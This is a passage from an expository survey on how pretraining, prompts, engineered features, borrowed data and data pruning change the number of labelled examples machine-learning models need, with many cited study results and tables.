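3. They discarded the network's last layer, which is a simple classifier, and kept the layer before it, which produces 1,024 numbers for each clip.
4. For a new word, they trained a new last layer on five clips of the word and 128 clips of other words, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

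The discarded layer could only compute weighted sums, so the network could recognize the 760 words only if its earlier layers produced similar numbers for clips of the same word, whoever was speaking. Because words share sounds, these numbers are also useful for words outside the 760.

When clips of a word have similar feature values, a classifier can learn the word from a few of them. Suppose it has to estimate the word's average value on some feature to within 0.25. If the standard deviation across clips is about 2, this takes about 64 clips, because the error in an average of n clips is about 2/√n. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, four clips are enough.

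With five clips per word, the average F1 score was 0.75 for 180 new words in the nine languages and 0.65 for 260 words in 13 other languages. DataPerf relies on this transfer to new languages for Portuguese and Indonesian, which are not among the nine. The scores are higher than those in the DataPerf contest, but the task was easier because each recogniser detected only one word.

More training data for the extractor helped. Mazumder and colleagues also trained separate extractors for six languages, on 165 words each, and these gave an average F1 score of only 0.58. Even Kinyarwanda scored higher with the nine-language extractor, which had no additional Kinyarwanda data. The single-language extractors produced 192 numbers per clip instead of 1,024, which may account for part of the gap.

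Lin and colleagues compared recognisers of English commands built with and without an extractor, which none of the tests above did. They trained the extractor on about 200 million two-second YouTube clips. With 50 clips for each of 35 words, a classifier on its embeddings did at least as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000 clips per word. With 10 clips per word, it matched the from-scratch network trained on 125. The embeddings also made synthesised speech usable as training data. When trained only on synthesised clips, the from-scratch network reached 56.7% accuracy and the classifier reached 92.6%.

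### The exchange rate for images and text

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, measured how much self-supervised pre-training, which needs no labels, helps on ImageNet. They made two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it, changing its colours and blurring it, and trained a network to give the two copies similar embeddings and copies of different photographs different ones. Then they continued training with labels for 1%, 10% or 100% of the photographs. One per cent is 12,811 labels, or fewer than 13 per category.

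| Network | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | 100% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels only | 12.3% | 52.0% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised first | 57.9% | 68.4% | 76.3% |
| Largest network, self-supervised first | 74.9% | 80.1% | 83.1% |

For ResNet-50, pretraining added 46 points at 1% of the labels, 16 at 10% and nothing at 100%. The labels-only runs at 1% and 10% used no strong augmentation, so a better recipe would probably narrow those gaps. Pretraining helped the largest network even with every label, as that network reached only 80.5% when trained from labels alone. With pretraining, it reached 80.1% using a tenth of the labels, a saving of roughly nine labels in ten, though the pretraining still used all 1.28 million photographs.

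A developer can give a pretrained language model a prompt, which describes a text task in words and leaves a blank for the model to fill in. The alternative is to add a new final layer, which has to learn what the categories mean from labels alone. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) trained the same model both ways on samples ranging from 10 examples to the full dataset. For each accuracy that both versions reached, they measured how many more examples the version without a prompt needed. The average of these gaps estimates how many labeled examples the prompt saves.

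A prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and about 750 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. For judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was worth minus 420 examples, meaning that it made results worse. MNLI has almost 393,000 examples, so a gain of 3,500 matters little to someone who has all of them.

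Le Scao and Rush also replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On MNLI, the prompt still saved nearly as many labeled examples, but on CB, a task with only 250 examples, the number it saved fell from 90 to 12. With few labels, most of the benefit came from the meaning of the answer words, which the model had already learned.

A larger pretrained model can also reduce the number of labels needed. In *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained four sizes of the language model T5 on between 32 and 2,048 examples of 12 tasks. With four times as many training examples, the version with 800 million weights usually did about as well as the one with 3 billion. On BoolQ, the smaller version scored 77.0% after training on 128 examples, close to the 77.5% of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and had at most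 64 examples in its prompt.

Extra examples helped much less when the model had to answer questions from memory. On one collection of questions, going from 32 to 2,048 examples raised the 800-million-weight model's score from 55.2 to 70.3 when it could choose among listed answers, but only from 9.6 to 11.8 when it had to produce the answer itself. A few thousand labelled questions about other facts cannot teach the model the capital of Micronesia, which it has to have learned in pretraining.

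### Savings measured in 2025 and 2026

Rost, Figlia and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings*, used DINOv3, a recent self-supervised image network, to turn each underwater photograph into 768 numbers. They then trained a logistic regression on these numbers to sort the photographs into 20 categories. They compared it with the published macro F1 score of 88.9% for ConvNeXt, a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained on all 6,559 labelled photographs. The logistic regression scored 81.8% with 260 labels, 88.5% with 1,779 and 91.5% with all 6,559. DINOv3's features therefore cut the number of labels needed to roughly match ConvNeXt by a factor of about 3.7.

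Part of that saving may come from how Rost and colleagues chose the 1,779 photographs. They took up to 144 per category, and 12 of the 20 categories have fewer than 144, so the sample includes every available label for octopuses, sharks and ten others. All the savings come from the eight most common categories, mostly fish, corals and sea anemones, where extra labels add little to a macro F1 score with any model. Rost and colleagues did not retrain ConvNeXt on the same balanced sample, which would have shown how much of the saving came from the features alone.

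Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, used a more careful method for heart traces. They fitted the same floor + a/n^b curve as above to each model's error and compared pretrained networks with a strong network trained from scratch. For training sets of 250 to 1,000 examples, they calculated what share of the examples a pretrained network needed to match the one trained from scratch. The last column is calculated from that share.

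| Pretrained model | Recordings in pretraining | Share of examples needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | 10.7 million | 0.30 to 0.62 | 1.6 to 3.3 times |
| ECG-CPC | 10.7 million | 0.21 to 0.40 | 2.5 to 4.8 times |
| ECG-JEPA | 174,000 | 0.11 to 0.42 | 2.4 to 9 times |

The paper's summary gives the saving in labels as 3.3 to 9 times, but those are the three models' best figures. Away from those, the saving was closer to two times. The model with by far the least pretraining data had the largest saving, so the size of the pretraining set alone doesn't determine how useful the features are. Several of the eight pretrained models in the benchmark did not beat the from-scratch network at all.

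The label savings were at least as large on payment data. For two merchants in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), a pretrained network with 25% of the labels beat the same network trained from scratch on all of them. For a third business, which had only 732 positive examples, the pretrained network reached 27.75% recall with 10% of the labels, while the network trained from scratch reached 10.41% with all of them.

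The choice of pretrained network matters too. In *VoxForge* (2026), the paper's network used a tenth of the labels on one set of CT scans and matched a rival pretrained network that used all of them, even though the rival's pretraining had included the test images without their labels. On another dataset, the rival did better with 5% and 10% of the labels. A network's lead on small datasets can also disappear on larger ones. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), a brain-scan network scored about 15% higher than other models on an Alzheimer's task with 16 to 256 positive examples, but all the models scored similarly with the full dataset.

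### Learned features as stored data

In these studies, pretraining reduced the number of labels needed for the new task, but it used far more data than it saved. The DINOv3 network that Rost and colleagues used had learned from a larger "teacher" network trained on 1.7 billion images, while ConvNeXt was pretrained on about 1.3 million. Rost and colleagues point out that they compared two ways of using a large pretraining set, with one set about a thousand times larger than the other.

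Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much data pretraining is worth. They pretrained language models on English text, trained them further on Python code, and asked how much additional Python a model trained from scratch would need to do as well. They call this amount the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed the formula

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

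where D_F is the number of Python characters available, N is the number of weights in the model, and the fitted constants are k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

If α were zero, pretraining would be worth the same amount of Python however much the developer already had. The measured α is close to zero. Ten times as much Python multiplies D_T by only about 1.5, so the multiplier, D_T divided by D_F, falls by a factor of 6.6. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining was worth about 300 million more characters, roughly a thousand times what the developer had. The pretraining text had 24 billion characters, so about 80 characters of English were equivalent to one character of Python. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the transfer was about ten times larger when the developer had very little Python.

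Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, propose a different formula for images. It models error as a constant plus three terms: one shrinks with more pretraining data, one with a larger model and one with more task data. Pretraining data had the largest effect and task data the smallest. Because the terms are added, no amount of task data can remove the pretraining term, so better pretraining lowers the floor of the task's learning curve. By contrast, in Hernandez and colleagues' account, a developer with enough Python code would eventually stop benefiting from pretraining.

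The ImageNet results are mixed on whether learned features are only stored data. ResNet-50's gain vanished once every photograph had a label, as that view predicts, but the largest network kept a lead of 2.6 points. Yang and colleagues tested networks of up to 38 million weights, and nobody has shown that their formula holds with unlimited task data.

### One extractor, many tasks

The usual reply to the stored-data argument is that a team trains an extractor once and other people use it many times. The count below uses the 1,455,300 training clips of DataPerf's keyword extractor. It assumes this extractor would save as many labels as the one Lin and colleagues tested, with which 50 clips per word were as effective as 1,000 without it.

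| Words to recognise | Labelled clips without an extractor | Labelled clips with one, including its own training |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35,000 | 1,457,050 |
| 440 | 440,000 | 1,477,300 |
| 1,532 | 1,532,000 | 1,531,900 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,955,300 |

The extractor must be used for about 1,530 words to save as many examples as its training took. Someone who needs only 35 words would save nothing by training it, but loses nothing by using it once it exists. For the YouTube extractor, with its 200 million clips, the threshold would be about 210,000 words.

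Most words have too few clips for training from scratch. *Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus*, by Mazumder, Chitlangia and colleagues, reports that the collection behind DataPerf's pools has 23.4 million clips, an average of about 69 per word. That's enough for training on embeddings but far short of the 1,000 in the from-scratch column.

A self-supervised extractor uses no labels, so it saves labels from the first task onwards. It saves 4,780 photographs on the underwater dataset, and it would take about 356,000 such datasets to save as many images as the 1.7 billion used to train it. But photographs from the web cost little, while a marine biologist has to label the underwater ones, so the extractor still saves money for a team that pays for expert labels.

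### Where the savings stop

Features help less when the new task is unlike the pretraining data. *Cryo-Bench* (Kaushik, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 pretrained satellite-image networks on mapping glaciers, sea ice and ice shelves, which are rare in the collections used for pretraining. It scored each map from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct map. With all the labels, a network trained from scratch averaged 69.31 and the best frozen pretrained network 67.86, a small but statistically significant gap. The from-scratch network had the advantage of using every measurement channel and the whole image, while several pretrained networks could take only part of the input. With 10% of the labels, five of the pretrained networks beat the from-scratch network, so even poorly matched features helped when labels were scarce.

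The mismatch between the pretraining data and the task can also be complete. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), more pretraining lowered the error on every dataset except the genome of the house cat. On an encyclopedia of fictional facts, more pretraining helped only up to a point, after which adding examples from the encyclopedia helped more, presumably because ordinary text contains no facts about an invented world.

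Features can also lack a distinction that the task needs. A network trained to give a photograph and its recoloured copy similar embeddings learns to ignore colour, so its features are poorly suited to judging whether fruit is ripe. A feature extractor trained to spot spoken keywords learns to give the same features whoever is speaking, so it should be bad at recognising speakers. More labels can't restore the missing information. This may partly explain why ConvNeXt beat DINOv3's frozen features on sea slugs, 0.92 to 0.86. The classifier using the frozen features labelled 16% of flatworms as sea slugs, but the test set had only 13 flatworms and 20 sea slugs.

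Freezing the extractor, as DataPerf does, makes the learning curve flatten early because extra labels can improve only the small classifier on top. Using every ImageNet label, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues reached 71.7% accuracy with a simple classifier on ResNet-50's frozen features, 76.3% when they trained the whole network further, and 76.6% when they trained from labels alone. In *Recurrent Domain Incremental Adaptation of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026), the score on one task with frozen features was 0.936 with 100 labels and changed little beyond 200, while the score on another kept improving until about 400.

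Updating the extractor along with the classifier, known as fine-tuning, usually improves the best performance a model can reach. In *Why Freeze the Encoder?* (2025), which studies user behaviour, fine-tuning added 10.6 points to a ranking score but made each pass through the data take 2.2 times as long. For the ice maps, four pretrained networks overtook the from-scratch one on average after careful fine-tuning. Freezing the extractor seems to offer some protection against wrong labels. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) reports that fine-tuned networks always beat frozen ones when the labels were clean, but that with noisy labels on one dataset, two frozen networks matched or beat their fine-tuned versions.

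Fine-tuning does not always remove the limits of pretraining. ECG-JEPA, the heart-trace network with the largest label savings, levelled off at a higher error than ECG-CPC even when fine-tuned, so Al-Masud and colleagues recommend it only for fewer than about 1,000 examples. Hernandez and colleagues found that with more than about 100 million characters of Python, their smallest models did better when trained from scratch, as if the pretrained weights were a bad starting point that further training could not overcome.

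With very many labels, a pretrained network may not be worth its size. *Multi-Year Geospatial Reasoning using Interannually-Consistent Historical Predictions as a Free Input Modality* (2026) used 5.4 million labelled pixels to train a crop-mapping network of 2.6 million weights from scratch. The paper argues that a much larger pretrained network would risk overfitting, and cites its own 12-million-weight version as a sign of this.

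## Hand-built features compared with more examples

A pretrained network can supply features for photographs, speech and text. Before such networks became common, researchers designed features by hand, and people who work with tabular data often still do. Two older studies suggest how much extra examples help when features are built by hand, but their results seem to conflict. In one, thousands of extra photographs barely improved an object detector. In the other, ten ratings of a new film were more useful than a detailed description for predicting what people would think of it.

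### Early tests on photographs and films

*Do We Need More Training Data?* (Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues, 2015) studied the standard object detectors of its day. These detectors describe each patch of a photograph using HOG, a set of hand-designed features that record the strength and direction of edges. A template gives each feature a weight, and the detector slides the template across the photograph, looking for patches where the weighted sum of the features is high. A bus looks different from the front and from the side, so a detector usually combines several templates, each trained on one group of examples.

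The researchers collected 81,075 labelled objects in 11 categories, about 13 times as many as the standard collection had for the same categories. Average precision rose quickly at first, but had nearly levelled off at about ten templates with a hundred examples each. After that it rose slowly, with the logarithm of the number of examples. At the rate of the fastest-improving category, motorbikes, reaching 95% would take about 10^12 examples.

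More examples sometimes made a detector worse, because common software kept the same setting for every dataset size and the detector overfitted as examples were added. The decline disappeared when Zhu and colleagues chose the setting separately for each size. Even then, a single face template trained only on frontal faces did better than one trained on faces from every angle, including those frontal faces.

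These detectors had a high error floor because the model was too limited, and the HOG features could have supported a much lower one. With the same features, a detector made of movable parts reached 91% on faces after training on fewer than 200 faces, while the separate templates reached 76% with 900. The researchers estimated that the templates would need about 10^10 faces to catch up, or 50 million times as many as the part-based detector. A part-based detector uses the same weights for a part in every pose, and it can match arrangements of parts that never occurred in its training set.

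The better detector also used the positions of facial landmarks, which annotators had marked. A part-based detector without those marks reached only 79%, so most of the 15-point gain depended on the landmark labels. On buses, which had no such marks, using parts raised the score from 56% to 63%. The study shows a limit to what extra examples can do for one kind of model, but it did not test better features.

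Pilászy and Tikk (2009), in *Recommending new movies*, found that a simple predictor with ten ratings of a new film did better than a method that used up to 140,000 features from the film's description. They used the ratings that Netflix had released for a public competition. A common way to predict such ratings is to give every person and every film a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products gives the rating. A new film has no ratings from which to learn its list, so Pilászy and Tikk learned a formula that builds the list from the description.

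A hypothetical example shows why it is hard for a film's description to be as useful as ten ratings. Suppose individual ratings differ from the film's average by about one star. The average of k ratings is then off by about 1/√k stars, which is 0.32 for ten ratings. A description that predicts the film's average to within half a star is worth four ratings, and it has to get within 0.32 stars to be worth ten. In these terms, Pilászy and Tikk found that the description was worth fewer than ten ratings.

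The two results are consistent. The first ten ratings of a film fall on the steepest part of a learning curve, whereas Zhu and colleagues added photographs to templates that already had hundreds. Ratings also contain information that a film's description lacks, since two films can share a director, a cast and a genre and still differ greatly in quality. Another photograph of a motorbike, by contrast, mostly repeats what the earlier ones showed.

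### Expert features on Kaggle

In a table, each row is an example and each column is a feature, such as a blood pressure or a branch code. Tschalzev and colleagues measured how much adding calculated columns helps, using tables from Kaggle, a website where companies post prediction problems with prizes. They started with 77 popular competitions and kept ten for which they could rebuild a leading entry. They took only the data preparation steps from each entry.

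They then tuned seven kinds of model on each table, once with standard preparation, such as filling in missing values, and once with the expert's features. Kaggle scored the predictions against hidden answers. Because the competitions use different measures, the researchers reported the fraction of entries on the final leaderboard that each result would have beaten, so 0.962 means 96.2% of the entries. The table below gives the best single model for the six competitions in which the experts also calculated features from the test rows, which Kaggle provides without labels.

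| Competition | Training rows | Standard preparation | Expert features | Expert features, test rows included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon employee access | 32,769 | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.991 |
| Otto product categories | 61,878 | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.923 |
| Santander customer satisfaction | 76,020 | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.975 |
| Santander customer transactions | 200,000 | 0.518 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| IEEE fraud detection | 590,540 | 0.662 | 0.988 | 0.992 |
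| Porto Seguro insurance claims | 595,212 | 0.656 | 0.994 | 0.995 |

Hand-built features helped most on the three largest of the six tables, so a good feature can still add a lot with half a million rows. Six tables from different businesses are not enough to show that size caused the larger gains.

On the two smallest tables, the expert features made results slightly worse unless they used the test rows. Many of these features are counts or averages, such as how often a category occurs, and test rows improve a count even without labels. Test rows also let the features adapt when the new cases differ from the old ones. A bank could use new rows this way when it scores a batch of customers overnight, but not when it has to approve a payment within a second.

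One feature from the Santander transaction competition shows what an expert can add. The bank supplied 200 unnamed columns of numbers, and entrants had to predict which customers would make a certain transaction. For every number, the winning entry recorded whether it appeared elsewhere in its column and, if so, with which labels. The table shows this feature for one column and six invented customers.

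| Customer | Number | Made the transaction | Labels of other customers with the same number | New category | Number after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.31 | no | yes, no | both | 7.31 |
| B | 7.31 | yes | no, no | only "no" | 7.31 |
| C | 7.31 | no | no, yes | both | 7.31 |
| D | 8.20 | yes | yes | only "yes" | 8.20 |
| E | 8.20 | yes | yes | only "yes" | 8.20 |
| F | 6.57 | no | none | unique | 7.48 |

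The category leaves out the customer's own label, since a new customer won't have one yet. F's number occurs only once, so the entry replaces it with the column's average, 7.48. Doing this for all 200 columns produces 600.

A model that handles rows one at a time cannot count how often a number occurs elsewhere in its column. The new columns contain these counts. Without them, a decision tree could isolate the number 7.31 with two cuts, one just below it and one just above, but it would have to do that for a great many numbers in each of 200 columns, and adding customers adds new numbers to isolate.

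Some of the other gains came from much simpler changes. On the insurance claims, XGBoost's score rose from 0.69 to 0.99 when each category got its own yes-or-no column, which is called one-hot encoding. In another competition, on claims at the insurer BNP Paribas Cardif, LightGBM rose from 0.35 to 0.99 when each category's average label replaced the category. CatBoost, a third program that combines decision trees, scored 1.0 there without this change because its training procedure builds such averages automatically. When learning software already builds a useful feature, the benefit no longer shows up as a gain from feature engineering.

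Experts also removed features, and in five of the ten competitions they ended up with fewer columns than they started with. The smallest table, from the Mercedes-Benz competition, had 4,209 training rows, and its expert cut the columns from 377 to 59. This is consistent with the peaking effect, which implies that a small table should have fewer features.

The leaderboard positions exaggerate the practical size of these gains. When thousands of entrants share their solutions, their scores bunch together, and a tiny improvement in accuracy can move an entry past hundreds of others. Tschalzev and colleagues point this out. They also had no error bars, because training more than 200,000 models once already took a lot of compute. The drop from 0.953 to 0.937 could easily be noise, while the rise from 0.518 to 0.962 is much harder to dismiss as noise. The choice of competitions also favours hand-built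 features, because in each one over a thousand people had already searched the data for something the standard approach had missed.

### Three patterns that models miss

Features made for one bank's columns do not carry over to another table. In *TabPrep*, Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues (2026) looked for general patterns behind such features and wrote a program of the same name that adds columns for three of these patterns.

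The first pattern is arithmetic between columns. Suppose a lender accepts applicants whose debt is below 40% of their income. Decision trees cut one column at a time, so they can only approximate this sloping boundary with a staircase of cuts on income and debt. If incomes and debts are both spread evenly between 0 and 100,000, a staircase with ten equal steps gets about 1% of applicants wrong, and one with 20 steps gets 0.5% wrong. With a column for debt divided by income, a single cut at 0.4 is enough. More rows can gradually replace this kind of feature, because a tree needs examples near each step to place it correctly, and a larger table therefore supports a finer staircase.

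TabPrep adds up to 2,000 arithmetic columns, starting with divisions, which are the hardest for models to approximate, and then multiplications, subtractions and additions. It doesn't identify which columns are useful, so the model still has to select them.

The second pattern is an effect that depends on a category, such as a shop, a postcode or a customer. A £200 payment is normal for a customer who usually spends £400 but suspicious for one who usually spends £40. TabPrep therefore divides a number by its average within the category, or subtracts that average. It also replaces each category, or combination of categories, with the average label of its rows. It calculates this label average for each row using only other parts of the training data. Otherwise, the feature for a postcode with only one row would be that row's own label, and the model would learn to rely on values that reveal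 the answer in training but don't help on new data.

In the third pattern, a number works as a code. The day of the month and a sales district's number look like quantities, but district 12 need not resemble district 13. The recurring numbers in the Santander table behaved similarly. TabPrep rounds such numbers, combines several columns into one category, and again uses the average label.

In tests of existing models on these patterns, LightGBM's built-in handling of categories captured none of the category effects. Only CatBoost learned the effects of combined categories. No model learned to compare a number with its category's average without an added column.

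Tschalzev and colleagues measured the gains on real data with TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables. They added TabPrep to four models, including a linear model, LightGBM and TabPFN-2.5, a tabular foundation model. Developers train such a model in advance on a very large number of tables. A user then gives it the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, and it returns predictions without any change to its weights.

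The researchers tried 200 settings for each model and switched TabPrep on in a quarter of them, so that tuning could reject the extra columns where they made results worse. On 24 of the 51 tables, at least one of the four models beat the best earlier result from any of 25 tuned models. Adding two newer foundation models, TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, to the comparison reduced the count to 19. On average across all the tables, TabPFN-2.5 with TabPrep did better than either newer model without it.

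Counting new records in this way favors TabPrep, since the count takes the best of four models on each table after seeing the results, and some of the records were by small margins. With the extra columns, training a LightGBM model also typically took six times as long. Two older programs that generate features automatically were much slower. OpenFE took 19 times as long and failed to finish on 22 of the tables, while autofeat took 180 times as long and failed to finish on 33.

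Larger tables gained more from TabPrep. On the 15 tables with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows, LightGBM with the added columns beat AutoGluon, a program that combines many tuned models. One reason is that an average label is an estimate, which becomes more accurate with more rows. For a yes-or-no label, the average over a postcode with four rows can be off by 0.25, but with 100 rows the error is nearer 0.05. This kind of feature therefore gains value as the table grows, whereas a ratio column loses some of its advantage.

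### Newer tabular foundation models

Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, asked whether the gains from feature engineering shrink as the foundation models improve. They tested 12 models, made up of successive versions from two families, TabPFN and TabICL. Seven sorted rows into categories and five predicted numbers. The 13 test tables, from TabArena, had 748 to 1,538 rows, small enough for the first version of TabPFN, which accepts at most 1,024 training rows.

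The 26 transformations included logarithms, one-hot encoding, sorting numbers into bins, dropping columns, and six variants of TabPrep. The researchers applied one transformation at a time and compared a model's results on the transformed table with its results on the original, using the model's default settings and 30 splits into training and test rows.

Over eight classification tables, the median gain in F1 from the best transformation fell from 1.21 points out of 100 with TabPFN version 1 to 0.25 with version 3. On regression tasks, the best reduction in TabPFN's error fell from 2.06% in version 2 to 0.19% in version 3. For TabICL, the best gain in F1 fell from 0.73 points to 0.10 between its two versions. The typical transformation did not help any version of either model.

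Even the gain of 0.25 is probably too high. Wu and colleagues picked the best transformation for each table after seeing the test results, and the largest of 16 to 26 noisy numbers will usually be above zero even if none of the transformations works. The decline between versions appeared on five of eight tables for TabPFN classification and on four of five for number prediction, and the statistical evidence was borderline under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests.

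On the study's table of website addresses labeled as phishing or legitimate, one-hot encoding raised TabPFN version 1's score from 84.3 to 87.8. Version 3 scored 90.6 on the original columns and 90.7 with one-hot encoding, so it did better without any feature work than version 1 did with it. Version 3 apparently already had much of what the encoding supplied, either from its pretraining or from its design.

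A second table, on the noise made by aircraft wing sections, shows less steady progress than the medians do. It gives typical errors in decibels, averaged over the 30 splits.

| TabPFN version | Original columns | With TabPrep | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.112 | 1.101 | 1.0% lower |
| 2.5 | 1.134 | 1.030 | 9.2% lower |
| 2.6 | 1.082 | 1.078 | 0.4% lower |
| 3 | 1.008 | 1.022 | 1.3% higher |

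Only version 2.5, which the TabPrep experiments used, gained much. Its error with TabPrep came close to that of version 3 without TabPrep.

TabPrep typically hurt the newest version of each family on both kinds of task, lowering F1 by 1.5 to 1.6 points and raising error by 2.6% to 4.1%. Part of this may come from how the pipeline ran. On the wing data, version 3 had an error of 1.008 with the original columns and 1.501 with TabPrep minus its arithmetic columns. If TabPrep had only added columns to the originals, removing some of the added columns should have brought the error back towards 1.008. Either the remaining columns made the model's predictions much worse, or the original numbers did not reach the model intact. Sorting numbers into bins raised the error even more, to 3.5 with bins of equal width, because it discards the differences between numbers in the same bin.

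### How far the two studies disagree

| | TabPrep, Tschalzev and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 51, including 15 with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows | 13, with at most 1,538 rows in total |
| Models | A linear model, LightGBM, the neural network TabM, TabPFN-2.5 | TabPFN versions 1 to 3, TabICL versions 1 and 2 |
| Settings | Up to 200 tried for each model | Defaults only |
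| Role of the new columns | An option that tuning could reject | Applied whether they helped or not |
| Main measure | Whether the best result on a table improved | The typical and the largest change within one model |

Because of these differences, both results can be right. Someone with 50,000 rows and time for tuning has good reason to add engineered columns, since tuning can exclude them where they don't help. Someone with 1,000 rows and a recent foundation model has little reason to apply a standard transformation in the hope that it helps. Averages of labels are also least reliable on small tables, so the setting that Wu and colleagues chose puts TabPrep at a disadvantage. They argue instead that a good feature should help most when a model has few rows to learn from. That is plausible for a ratio column, but much less so for an average over four labels.

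On Kaggle, features helped most when someone studied a table with hundreds of thousands of rows and designed columns for it. Neither study covers this case. The 26 transformations and TabPrep are general-purpose. TabPrep's developers describe it as a simple baseline, not an upper limit on what feature engineering can achieve. It is unknown whether TabPFN version 3 would find the recurring numbers in the Santander table unaided.

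None of the three studies of tabular data trained the same model on increasing amounts of one table, with and without the new features. Without those learning curves, the equivalent sample size is unknown, so these results don't show whether the Santander feature helped as much as training on twice as many customers or a hundred times as many.

### Borrowing examples from related tables

Wu and colleagues did run one experiment with more examples. Instead of collecting rows of the same kind, they borrowed rows from another public dataset on a similar subject. The method works as follows:

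1. Match the columns of the borrowed table to those of the original.
2. Measure how far each borrowed row is from the most similar rows that need a prediction, and keep the closer group.
3. Train a reference model on the original training rows, and keep the borrowed rows whose labels agree best with its predictions.
4. Give the remaining borrowed rows to the foundation model as extra labelled examples.

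The third step guards against a source whose data was measured or labelled differently. It also removes rows that could have corrected a mistake in the reference model, so the method probably gains less from a good source than it could.

The borrowed rows helped most clearly on the wing data, where they came from University of Bristol wind-tunnel measurements that included one of the same wing shapes. They helped TabPFN with both the original columns and the best transformation. They helped TabICL only when the researchers also added features that combined pairs of numbers.

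The gains were smaller on the other two tables and depended on which features the model had. For concrete strength, the borrowed rows described geopolymer concrete, which uses a different binder. For maternal health, they came from a later survey of patients in Bangladesh that had no middle risk category in its labels.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the best way to improve strong foundation models is shifting from rearranging a table's contents to adding new information. A new wind-tunnel measurement adds information, as the ten ratings did for a new film. The borrowed rows are thin evidence for this, because the results come from three tables and the researchers did not use separate validation data to choose the settings. Borrowing rows also requires a suitable source, and the researchers found no public dataset that matched any of the other ten tables closely enough to try.

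## When a smaller curated set beats the full set

In the selection experiments above, a well-chosen set of examples at best matched a somewhat larger random set. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a small curated set can match or beat the whole pool it came from, which has held in some experiments but not in others. Theory published since 2022 explains part of this difference by the size of the pool, the accuracy of its labels and the quality of the ranking used to choose which examples to discard.

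### Faster than the power law

When error above the floor falls like a/n^b, each further improvement of the same size needs more data than the one before. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, estimate that going from 3% error to 2% might take ten times as many examples. They took this as a sign that many examples in a large dataset are redundant. If so, pruning, which means discarding part of a training set and training on the rest, could give a much lower error for the same number of training examples.

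They worked out the idea for a perceptron, a classifier that adds up weighted features and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total:

1. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights labels a large pool of random examples, so every label is correct by definition.
2. A "probe" perceptron trains briefly on the pool.
3. The probe's total for each example shows how far the example lies from the probe's boundary between yes and no. Examples near the boundary are hard, and distant ones are easy.
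4. A new perceptron trains on only the hardest part of the pool.

When the new perceptron trains on n randomly chosen examples, its error falls like 1/n. If it trains on the hardest examples instead, the error can fall exponentially, with each extra batch cutting it by a constant factor. This is because once a model has the boundary roughly right, examples near the boundary still help locate it, while distant ones add almost nothing. The exponential decline lasts only if the fraction of the pool kept after pruning shrinks as the pool grows. If the fraction is fixed, for example at the hardest half, the error soon goes back to falling like 1/n.

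The faster curve is plotted against the number of examples kept after pruning, but someone has to collect the much larger pool first, so the method saves more on training time than on data collection. The advice reverses for small pools, where keeping the hardest examples works worse than choosing at random and keeping the easiest works better. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained an image network on CIFAR-10.

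The exponential decline also needs an almost perfect ranking. If the probe's boundary is tilted 10 degrees from the teacher's, some examples that look hard are really easy, and keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. On this kind of data, a perceptron tilted 10 degrees misclassifies 5.6% of examples, and one tilted 20 degrees misclassifies 11.1%. A developer therefore needs a fairly accurate model before aggressive pruning can help train a better one.

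On ImageNet, Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ways of ranking the images. Most did badly, but the best allowed them to discard about 20% of the images with almost no loss of accuracy. Their own method, which was among the best, needs no labels. It groups the images' embeddings into clusters and treats an image as hard if it lies far from the centre of its nearest cluster. They could discard much more data when fine-tuning pretrained networks. A network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet did at least as well when fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 as on all of it.

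Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, object that this kind of pruning, like any method that scores examples and keeps those with the best scores, changes the mix of examples. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 images with the same features, and 700 of them show a hawk. A trained model gives each image a 70% chance of showing a hawk, so its errors are largest on the other 300, which count as hard. A method that keeps the hardest 30% keeps those 300, and a model trained on them learns that such images never show hawks. A pool of a million images would give the same result, whereas a random 30% would still be about 70% hawks.

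Ayed and Hayou prove that, for methods with this flaw, some of the extra error remains however large the pool is. They expect problems when a method keeps 30% of the data or less, where random choice often does better in experiments. They suggest choosing 90% of the examples by score and 10% at random, because the random examples help correct the mix. They do not claim that this reliably beats random choice.

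The two theories are compatible. In the perceptron model, a single boundary gives the right answer for every example, and the student can represent it exactly, so that boundary is also right for any subset. These conditions don't hold when photographs are ambiguous or the model is too simple for the pattern.

### A labeller, a pruner and n examples

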